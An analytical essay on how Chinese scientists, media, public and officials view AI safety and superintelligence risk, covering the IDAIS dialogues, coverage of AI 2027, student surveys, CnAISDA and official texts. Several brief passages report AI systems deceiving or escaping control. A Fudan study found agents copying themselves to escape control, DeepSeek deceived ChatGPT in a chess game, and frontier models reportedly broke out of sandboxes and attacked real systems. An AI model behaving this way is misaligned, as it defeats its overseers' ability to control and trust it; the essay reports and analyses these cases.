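In Beijing in March 2024, the participants recommended red lines for AI development. They wanted to prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the recommendations. Two years later Zhipu was advertising how well GLM-5.3 could train other models, which is a step towards the red line on autonomous improvement but does not cross it.

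The next meeting, in Venice that September, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines. This would shift the burden of proof to companies, since at present outsiders generally have to show that a model is dangerous. The signatories also suggested that countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards. They wanted governments to agree on how to handle AI emergencies, and asked for funding for research on verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or country is keeping its promises.

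The dialogue moved to Shanghai in July 2025. In what became known as the Shanghai Consensus, the participants wrote that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for compulsory safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that other countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. As in Beijing, the scientists then presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

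At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the signatories put misuse first. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a warning about hackers. The signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after. They mentioned loss of control as a later challenge, and said the cyber threat should serve as a warning of it. Chinese companies rank these risks in a similar order. Starting with hackers may also be a sensible way to get governments to act, since they already understand that threat.

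IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories for the first four dialogues. The table counts those who live or work in China and leaves out Chinese researchers at foreign universities.

| Dialogue | All signatories | Based in China | Signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 (21%) | 4 |
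| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 (35%) | 4 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 8 |

The last column also counts only people based in China. Another list from the organisers, on IDAIS's page at FAR.AI, includes Zhang Ya-Qin among the Venice signatories. Counting him would raise the Venice row to 12 of 32.

Twenty-five people in China signed at least one of the four statements. Six of them signed three or more: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, the former diplomat Fu Ying and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. These six account for 19 of the 43 Chinese signatures, but each meeting has also added new people. Eight of the fifteen Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed an earlier statement.

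The lists also depend on whom the organisers invited and how far people had to travel, which is probably why the share of Chinese signatories is highest for the two meetings in China. Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI and the start-up Stepfun each had someone sign, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot is on any of the four lists. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory helped to host, but he is not on its list of signatories, although two of the laboratory's research scientists are. People may be missing from a list because they disagreed, were cautious about their official positions or were too busy.

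None of the dialogues produced a call for a ban on superintelligence like the one public figures made in October 2025. Several of the Chinese signatories build AI models for a living, and they can support red lines and compulsory tests while continuing to make those models more capable. Zeng came closer to supporting a ban in an interview four months after the October call, when he advised slowing down.

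### The mood in Beijing in 2026

WIRED reporter Will Knight attended BAAI's conference in Beijing in June 2026 and called his report *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. The sessions ranged from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA* (Bai, 2026) describes the shared fear as a "Chernobyl moment", a public disaster that would turn people against AI as the 1986 accident turned them against nuclear power. The phrase came from Stephen Casper, an American computer scientist who spoke by video, so it is better evidence of what the audience was willing to discuss than of what Chinese researchers think.

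Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expected AI to help hackers more than defenders at first but to strengthen defences in the long run. He thought countries could agree on safety standards more easily if they understood the risks in similar ways. An unnamed person at a leading Chinese AI company told Knight that safety was one reason the most advanced Chinese models were no longer open. That may be true of the speaker's company, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 the following month.

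Knight was more measured than his headline when he discussed the trip on WIRED's podcast in August. He said safety had been a major theme at the conference and came up often on his visits to laboratories and companies. But people in China seemed less attached than Americans to the idea of AGI as a "digital god", and more interested in making agents reliable. He thought they worried more about a financial crash or an agent on a hacking spree than about AI taking over.

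Knight also visited a professor at Fudan University who studies whether agents will copy themselves to other computers and adapt to escape control. The models did so with a little nudging, and the professor wanted to work with American researchers on preventing it. Such research deals with loss of control even if nobody in the laboratory mentions superintelligence, so Knight's impression of the general mood probably understates how much Chinese work is relevant to that risk.

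### Reading public statements

Chinese scholars have to consider what the Party will tolerate, so readers can't take everything they say in public at face value. Logogram explains that sensible people avoid contradicting official policy, and that a prominent person may repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own subjects, so what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think.

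Huang's 2015 article and Zhao's 2018 essay appeared well before top leaders said much about the dangers of advanced AI, so official instructions probably don't explain either. A 2026 speech that calls for both development and *anquan* is weaker evidence of the speaker's own concern, because it repeats the official formula. Samm Sacks, who attended the World AI Conference that July, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that officials and academics used careful language on the main stage, while people in the smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents.

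Most of the remarks that Logogram collected are in Chinese, often from events with an entirely Chinese audience, and nobody promoted them abroad. They would be very inefficient propaganda for Westerners, which is a reason to doubt Lao Mein's suspicion that such statements are for foreigners. The suspicion is more reasonable for the joint statements, which the signatories negotiated with foreign colleagues and published in English. Some scientists may also enjoy belonging to an international group of far-sighted experts. Logogram finds this motive most plausible for people who took up the subject recently and say little of substance.

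Some parts of Zeng's interview reveal more about his own views than others. Near the end he praises China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the official goal of a "community with a shared future", as almost anyone would when speaking to a *People's Daily* commentator. His claim that training on human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence is a technical judgement he did not need to make to follow the official line. His advice to slow down is stronger evidence of his own views, because the government wants China to lead in AI. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in October 2026 that Beijing had dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. If that attitude hardens, repeating Zeng's advice will take more courage than it did in February.

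So far, the scientists who speak up do not seem to have suffered for it. If Chinese society punished odd ideas as harshly as Lao Mein thought, they should have lost reputation or position. Yao still heads two parts of Tsinghua, Huang chairs BAAI, and Zeng leads a Beijing institute for AI safety and has served on a United Nations advisory body. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue appeared by video at an event on the dangers of AI held by the American senator Bernie Sanders. But these people were already eminent when they first said anything unusual, and that protects them, so their careers don't show that an unknown lecturer could safely do the same.

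The political limits are also tighter on other kinds of warning than on the argument that AI might escape everyone's control, which accuses nobody in particular. Tao, who wrote about AI as an instrument of authoritarian rule, did so under a government that puts pressure on scholars like him. His argument is probably underrepresented in China's public record, so counting only published opinions would underestimate how many people share it.

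### Younger researchers and humanities scholars

After reading Logogram's survey, one reader complained that Chinese thinking on the subject looked "narrow and shallow" if these were the people with the most relevant thoughts. The reader then checked a map that clusters the world's scientific papers by topic and found only eight AI safety clusters in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese. The ones the reader listed were mainly about attacks on models, explainability and safe reinforcement learning. Researchers can do useful work on those subjects without having an opinion about superintelligence.

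The dialogues give a slightly better impression. Of the 25 Chinese signatories, six are assistant or associate professors or research scientists: Yang Yaodong of Peking University, He Tianxing of Tsinghua, Pan Xudong of Fudan, and Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie of Shanghai AI Laboratory. No Chinese signatories at Ditchley Park held posts at that level, compared with one in Beijing and four each in Venice and Shanghai. Since the organisers set out to bring together senior scientists, these lists understate how many junior ones are concerned.

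Zeng also has younger colleagues. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* credits four other people at his institutions and seven at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Junior staff often work on whatever their director considers important, so we can't tell from the credits how many would have chosen the subject themselves. The same doubt applies to many of the students writing China's growing number of safety papers.

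New senior figures are still raising the concern. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, spoke publicly about the danger of self-improving AI, apparently for the first time. But he is the same kind of person as those who spoke before him.

Few humanities scholars in China have taken up superintelligence risk. The Chinese signatories include scholars of public policy and international relations, but no philosopher, historian or literary scholar. Zhao, the obvious candidate, is not on any of the four lists. Brian Wong, an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, is the clearest example of a younger scholar who has taken up the subject. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Wong takes the idea of existential risk from Western longtermist writing, which gives great weight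 to the distant future, and finds it instructive despite that movement's poor reputation.

Wong starts with the example of a chatbot whose goal is to make its user happy and which learns to flatter. It does what its developers trained it to do, but may leave the user worse off. He argues that people can disagree about whether it should serve the user's preferences or interests and still agree that an AI that threatens human survival is unacceptable. He wants China and the United States to develop shared tests for power-seeking and dangerous autonomy, work together against malicious groups that build AI agents, and let their universities cooperate more openly.

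Wong's example is limited evidence about mainland philosophy departments, because he is a Rhodes Scholar who writes in English at a university with close ties to the West. That background makes him one of the "interfaces" that Lao Mein thought were scarce. A philosopher at a provincial university who wanted to take up the subject could cite Zhao's essay but would have few colleagues to debate it with.

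## What Chinese readers hear and think about superintelligence

People in China who have never heard of Zhao Tingyang or Zeng Yi can still read about superintelligence on their phones, usually in a technology account's summary of an American essay. These summaries reach hundreds of thousands of readers and mostly present the argument as serious. Surveys suggest that few people in China are alarmed, though the pollsters did not look separately at those who had read the summaries.

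### From an American essay to a Chinese phone

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race to automate AI research. Both sides cut corners on safety despite signs that their systems have goals of their own. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee aligns its AI just in time and negotiates with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

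Less than a day later AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, posted a summary under a headline about a doomsday timeline. Sina Finance, a commercial site, and The Paper, a state media outlet, reposted it. A thread about the forecast on Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, soon passed 155,000 views. Some people there discussed how hard alignment would be, and one took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others called it half science fiction, perhaps written to influence American policy. Many resented its portrayal of China as the villain. AI Era's timeline left China out, so at least some of them must have looked at the original.

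Several Chinese articles gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, when it has 71. The writers probably copied one another, so the number of articles doesn't show how many people read the original closely.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026) examines coverage of *AI 2027* and three other essays, based on 61 main sources from mainland China. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the study as a fellow at GovAI.

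| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should stay ahead through a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | Countries may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
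| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race between America and China could end in loss of control | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Powerful AI brings several grave dangers, which people can defend against | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu had the liveliest discussions. Threads there on *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views, and those on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. The readership totals are estimates, and if they come from page views, a person who read five articles about Amodei counts five times. Even a million separate readers would be fewer than one in a thousand people in China. But AI Era and its rival Synced (机器之心) write for people interested in AI, so their readers probably include many engineers who build AI models.

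Two later essays, *AI 2027* and Amodei's, drew more articles than Aschenbrenner's had in 2024. Duff takes this as a sign of growing interest in very advanced AI, perhaps because of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Some of the interest was financial. Aschenbrenner's essay had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when his hedge fund was making high returns.

About 52 of the 61 sources (85%) took no position on the essay. Duff describes the overall tone as serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to have dinner, unaware that the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

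A neutral summary doesn't show that its readers, or even its writer, agree with the essay. Technology editors may cover a prediction of doom because people will click on it. AI Era's article on *AI 2027* also quoted critics who found the forecast unscientific. Duff analysed articles and discussions, which can't show how many silent readers were persuaded or changed their work.

The study is much better evidence that Chinese readers can find the argument. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and major technology and finance outlets covered them without any campaign by Western safety groups. Duff concludes that Chinese developers are less likely to build advanced AI without having heard about loss of control. That seems right, although developers who know the argument can still reject it or decide that someone else should deal with it.

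### What editors leave out

Competition between America and China is central to all four essays, but only about 26 of the 61 sources (43%) mentioned it, nearly always in passing. About 12 of the articles on *AI 2027* (60%) did so, compared with about four of those on Amodei's essay (18%). Part of the difference is probably due to the essays themselves. *AI 2027* tells the story of a race, which is hard to follow if one competitor is left out, while Amodei's essay describes several dangers, and an editor can drop one and keep the others.

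The lightest edits changed only a few words. Where Amodei wrote explicitly about the threat from the Chinese government, one technology account referred in general terms to people misusing AI to seize power. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Chinese Communist Party with "large state entities". AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* removed every event involving China. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial site, made the heaviest cut. It translated almost all of Amodei's essay but deleted the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

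Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices without instructions from the state, because the originals are accessible and some Chinese sources discuss the passages about China openly. Editors may also expect their readers to care more about technology than geopolitics, which would help explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay about deterrence, got only six articles.

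Writers have good reason to be careful anyway. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after a clip of Xi Jinping talking about living to 150 spread abroad, one WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it. The message stayed visible on the sender's computer but disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tested the same phrase and concluded that the system had removed it automatically. Writers have to guess where the limits are, and an account with millions of followers has a lot to lose by guessing wrong. A paragraph about the Party is unlikely to attract enough readers to justify the risk.

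As a result, the most sensitive material tends to survive where few people see it. One of the most faithful early retellings of *AI 2027*, which called it a science fiction article, covered model theft and Taiwan but had only 24 views after two weeks. A writer with a personal blog discussed Chinese espionage and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers, using the nickname "East Big" (东大) for China.

These cuts weaken any argument whose main examples are about state power. Amodei warns that powerful AI could help a government make its rule permanent. Wall Street News kept his general points about authoritarian misuse, so its readers still learned that AI could serve a dictator, but not which government he had in mind or why. They could easily assume he meant a government other than their own.

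Removing China from *AI 2027* removes the reason its developers carry on despite warning signs, which is their fear of losing the race. Without a rival, they simply look careless. The danger then seems to be a problem for engineers at OpenAI, and a reader has less reason to think that an agreement between the US and China would help.

But the cuts may help the argument about loss of control reach more people. Many of the Zhihu users were annoyed by what they saw as hostility to China, and some suspected political motives. A reader who gets only the technical argument has less to be annoyed about. AI Era's article on Amodei called him "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American chip restrictions on China. Its readers could consider his views on AI before learning what he thinks of their government.

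The technical argument doesn't always reach Chinese audiences in full either. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a user of the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of Chinese-subtitled excerpts from a three-hour interview with two of its authors. The excerpts covered how AI might improve itself but stopped before the discussions of the race with China and of misalignment, which is the main reason to fear such AI.

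### A survey at two elite universities

In April 2024 Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students at China's most prestigious universities, 510 at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They asked the students directly about extinction and published the results in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid participants between 3 and 20 yuan. The students chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of their own universities.

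About 17% of the students (about 178) agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% (about 655) disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. The question closely followed one that the polling company YouGov had asked American adults, 44% of whom thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. The gap is large, but the two polls used different answer scales, and the first surveyed elite students rather than the general public.

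Half of the students agreed that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, and about a third disagreed. Many therefore expected AI to surpass people, if not to become superintelligent, but did not expect it to threaten humanity. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely than Peking students to expect it to overtake people.

Corvino and Li also asked which risks from AI worried students most. Surveillance came first, misinformation second and existential risk third, ahead of inequality, political tension and bias. Existential risk came second when only students' top choices were counted. But when students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. A student can consider extinction one of the worst things AI might do and still think nuclear war is more likely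 to cause it. American adults also put AI last on a nearly identical question, so the low ranking is not unique to China.

Of the students, 60.7% (about 624) thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% thought it would. Those who considered cooperation necessary may have been thinking of autonomous weapons or misinformation rather than loss of control. Still, the result suggests that many of them would welcome an argument about a shared danger, which is the part of *AI 2027* that Chinese editors often removed.

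Only 35% of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. American polls had found majorities in favour of a pause. Yet 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, even though 80% expected it to do more good than harm. They named surveillance as their leading worry, which is a reason to take their other answers seriously, since a student willing to raise that subject on a university forum would probably not be afraid to mention extinction.

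The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the students answered before DeepSeek became famous, before *AI 2027* came out and before AI agents broke into real companies. Any of these could have changed opinions at either university.

### What recent polls measure

Later polls asked many more people in China about AI, mostly whether they like it. Malay Mail (2026) reports an online Ipsos poll of 23,532 adults in 32 countries from 20 March to 3 April 2026. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) covers a poll by the communications firm Edelman, and S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports a survey of adults who use the internet. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each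 statement.

| Poll | Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products and services make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| KPMG, 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, 2025 | I embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% |
| S&P Global, 2026 | AI might replace my job | About half | About half |

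The Chinese figure for benefits ranges from 69% to 85% across polls, which shows that wording and samples matter. Online panels also tend to overrepresent educated city-dwellers, who may have gained the most from technology. Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large and consistent gap between the two countries.

Enthusiasm for AI products is a poor measure of what people think about superintelligence, because a person can love a translation app and still fear a system that nobody can switch off. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) provides a slightly better measure. In its 2025 survey of 33 countries, 40% of Generation Z respondents in both India and the United States considered the dangers of AI "very serious", and the share in China was far lower. But the answers don't show which dangers the respondents had in mind.

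The poll closest to the subject came from the London consultancy Public First, which found in June 2026 that loss of human control was among people's most common concerns about AI. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control", according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but China was not one of them, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. The student survey, though old, is therefore still better evidence on extinction than the larger polls.

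*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared how people in Germany and China rated the risk of many possible AI developments, with negative scores for low risk and positive ones for high risk. Chinese participants gave AI surpassing human intelligence a score of 40%, the same as AI supervising private life. Misuse by criminals scored 100%, because everyone who answered chose the highest rating. Such agreement suggests that few people answered, so the order of the risks is more informative than the exact scores.

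### Why there is little alarm

One explanation is that technology has made life better within living memory. The Star quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to get a clock so her children wouldn't be late for school. Now delivery drones fly over the grandmother's apartment, and she shops online too much. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, most leading chatbots are free, and ordinary shopping and map apps contain AI assistants. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that people already found AI useful, while dangers such as unemployment still seemed remote.

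In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian agrees that high-speed trains and mobile payments gave people good reasons to like technology, but she also describes the layoffs of the 1990s, when China exposed its state companies to the market. More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In one industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many had depended on their employers for housing, medical care and pensions as well as wages. Other people often blamed them for being lazy or unskilled.

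The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the attitude that grew out of this period a "last bus" mentality, the belief that change is unstoppable and that anyone who misses an opportunity will be left behind for good. Qian sees the same fear in the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in the crowds who queued in 2026 to have engineers install the agent OpenClaw, despite several government warnings about its security. She points out that someone who tells a pollster that AI is beneficial may be enthusiastic, afraid of falling behind, or both. Respondents may also mean that AI is good for the country, whatever it does to them.

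Most of the workers interviewed in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) felt some anxiety about AI, which supports Qian's account. One said he was worried, and thought the only way forward was to keep improving his skills so that AI would work for designers. If she is right, the polls overstate how happy people in China are about AI. Her account also helps explain why so few students wanted a pause, since people who think a change is inevitable have little reason to ask whether it should stop.

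But rising living standards can't be the whole explanation. India's economy has also grown quickly, and Indians have taken up smartphones and mobile payments within a generation, yet young Indians are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious. S&P Global found that two-thirds of Indian respondents thought AI might take their jobs, compared with about half in China.

A second explanation is that people in China have more immediate worries than loss of control. Youth unemployment is close to 17%, according to Asterisk. The students put surveillance first, and the Chinese participants in the German-Chinese study rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk. A Chinese feminist group has complained about tutorials for making sexual deepfakes, which circulate openly on social media.

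Fear of losing one's job explains the difference from America less well, because about half of the respondents in both countries thought AI might replace them. If that fear reduced concern about extinction, it should have done so in America too. Worry about surveillance doesn't explain the difference either, at least with Germany, where participants rated AI supervision of private life as riskier than Chinese participants did. And the students who worried about surveillance still ranked existential risk above inequality and bias.

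Official promotion of AI may explain some of the rest. The government wants AI in 90% of Chinese society by 2030, and The Star reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving. State media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. China doesn't allow independent unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. People can still read Kokotajlo or Amodei, but they hear less about ordinary failures as a result, which might make the more extreme warnings easier to believe.

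Many people also trust the government to keep AI under control. Some parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the authorities would not let a model produce anything harmful. The 85% of students who wanted regulation may have shared this trust, though the survey had no question about whether they expected regulation to work.

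## How concern about AI reaches Chinese policy

Many people in China trust the government to keep AI under control, assuming that officials know what could go wrong and will act on it. Officials do know about the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. This is hard to reconcile with Lao Mein's view that official AI guidelines are public relations. But few official texts about loss of control require companies to do anything yet.

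### From an expert's worry to a rule

Matt Sheehan, who has traced the origins of China's first AI regulations for the Carnegie Endowment, describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel. Real events and public complaints enter at the wide end. The leadership's ideology rules out some responses, and scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks argue over the rest. Ministries write the rules at the narrow end.

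The rules on deepfakes developed this way. In 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao spread quickly and raised fears about privacy and fraud. Researchers at Tencent promoted a more neutral term, "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which covers useful applications as well as forgeries. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, later adopted the term in rules that took effect in January 2023 and require providers to label synthetic content.

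Public anger can also influence policy. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described delivery riders who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. When the government later regulated recommendation algorithms, it included protections for workers whose schedules and pay depend on those algorithms.

People concerned about superintelligence started at a disadvantage in this system because they had no actual injuries to cite and had to rely on foreign research and hypothetical accidents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, summarizes much of this research for officials. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, translated part of CAICT's 2025 report on AI *anquan*. Four people with ties to CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the report, so their ideas could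 easily reach officials.

The CAICT report cited a German study of jailbreaks, Stanford University's AI Index, and an international list of the ten worst vulnerabilities in language models, which Tencent researchers had already used in a report of their own. The CAICT report listed failures of value alignment among the "unknown risks" that may come with fast-growing abilities.

They were less selective in recounting a chess game from February 2025, in which DeepSeek convinced ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a string of illegal moves and won. Ding notes that a YouTube chess channel had covered the match. One game is weak evidence that AI systems deceive, though an official may remember it longer than a benchmark score.

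Leaders often adopt a phrase before anyone has worked out what it requires. In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan* without naming the risks. A senior official from Jiangsu province then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". The vague wording lets experts argue that their own subject is what the leaders meant.

American campaigners work much more openly. In late 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed a protest at Anthropic and lawsuits meant to stop AI companies.

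Chinese scientists usually try to influence AI policy by writing confidential reports for the leadership, sitting on expert committees or helping to draft standards. One who organised a protest would probably lose influence with officials, and perhaps a job as well. The usual methods favour people who already have access, and arguments that serve an existing Party goal. A scientist will get further by offering to make AI controllable than by asking the country to stop building it. An idea that wins over the leadership faces less organised opposition than a bill in the US Congress. But outsiders can't easily tell which arguments are gaining support, because they see the documents that officials publish and none of the reports that officials ignored.

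### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, is the best-documented success of this insider approach. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark took part in a panel on AI safety at BAAI's conference in Beijing, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of creating one in China. A month later, the Third Plenum called for oversight, which some people took as encouragement.

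Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then rushed to set up institutes, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's national institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide about a national research network in a speech at the United Nations, and he later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. The rumours continued for months without an official announcement. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

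Zeng, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying helped build the network, and they were well connected. Xi Jinping had written Yao a public letter of praise, Xue advises the State Council (China's cabinet), and Fu is a former deputy foreign minister. Fu became the network's public advocate, although its website does not mention her. At least one of the founders had been as blunt in China as abroad. Yao had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

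CnAISDA is a network because China already had several organisations that wanted to serve as its AI safety institute. It brings together Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others, all of which remain independent. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing among them and left it free to decide later who should oversee frontier AI. Canada, France and India have also divided the work among existing institutions.

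The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which supports industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and has little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or may represent development in a group otherwise full of people worried about safety. The group's name also balances the two, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

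CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with other countries' institutes, advise the government and serve as a single point of contact for foreigners. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and Singer and colleagues found no sign that it would start testing them in China. Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no funding or full-time staff of its own, and its website was only in English.

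At the launch, however, the founders shared a proposal in both English and Chinese that mentions AI systems that might pose existential risks to humans. The two versions differ slightly. The English one calls for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese one calls only for early warnings. Thresholds require someone to measure them and to decide what happens when a model crosses one.

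Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Beijing prefers to deal with AI at the United Nations, but other governments had begun discussing frontier model testing in other forums, and China needed a body to represent it there. A network without a budget was a cheap way to join. It also gave a better platform to scientists who were sincerely worried about AI. CnAISDA is therefore good evidence of its founders' concern but only weak evidence that the leadership shares it.

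CnAISDA's founders hoped to use the new platform to gain influence in China. Chinese companies renewed their safety pledge under its name in July 2025, but the network cannot enforce it. The more important changes came in documents from the Party, the regulators and the standards committee.

### Loss of control in official texts

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a committee under China's science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it under human control at all times. Regulators were busy with political content at the time, and the norms had little visible effect on them.

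In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its second study session on AI. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University; Gao Wen had lectured at the first, in 2018. According to the official account, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

Such accounts report what Xi said but leave out the lecture. Zheng spoke publicly about the danger of self-improving AI three months later, but outsiders don't know whether he raised it with the Politburo. Xi asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2025, as he had after Gao's lecture in 2018. His request for warning and emergency systems was new, and it gave ministries specific systems to build.

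The standards committee TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration, has been more explicit. In September 2024 it published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covers the possibility of advanced AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes. The first version listed this last in a section on ethics, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. A year later the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles. It also added the danger that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

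Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory and also chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, so the results of an experiment at his laboratory can probably get into an official text more directly than results from anywhere else in China.

AI agents then made this abstract risk practical. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly identified "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents in a new policy. The phrase is narrower than it sounds. It would presumably cover an agent that deletes a customer's files and ignores instructions to stop, even though that threatens nobody's survival.

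On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, went further and called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of sandboxes (isolated test environments), evade their safety limits and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July, so Wang was probably thinking of that attack. Officials could now point to an accident, which the concern had lacked in Sheehan's funnel.

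The *Qiushi* article appeared on 16 November. According to Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Gao and his colleagues had made a similar argument in an academic paper five years earlier. Sheehan called the *Qiushi* article's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

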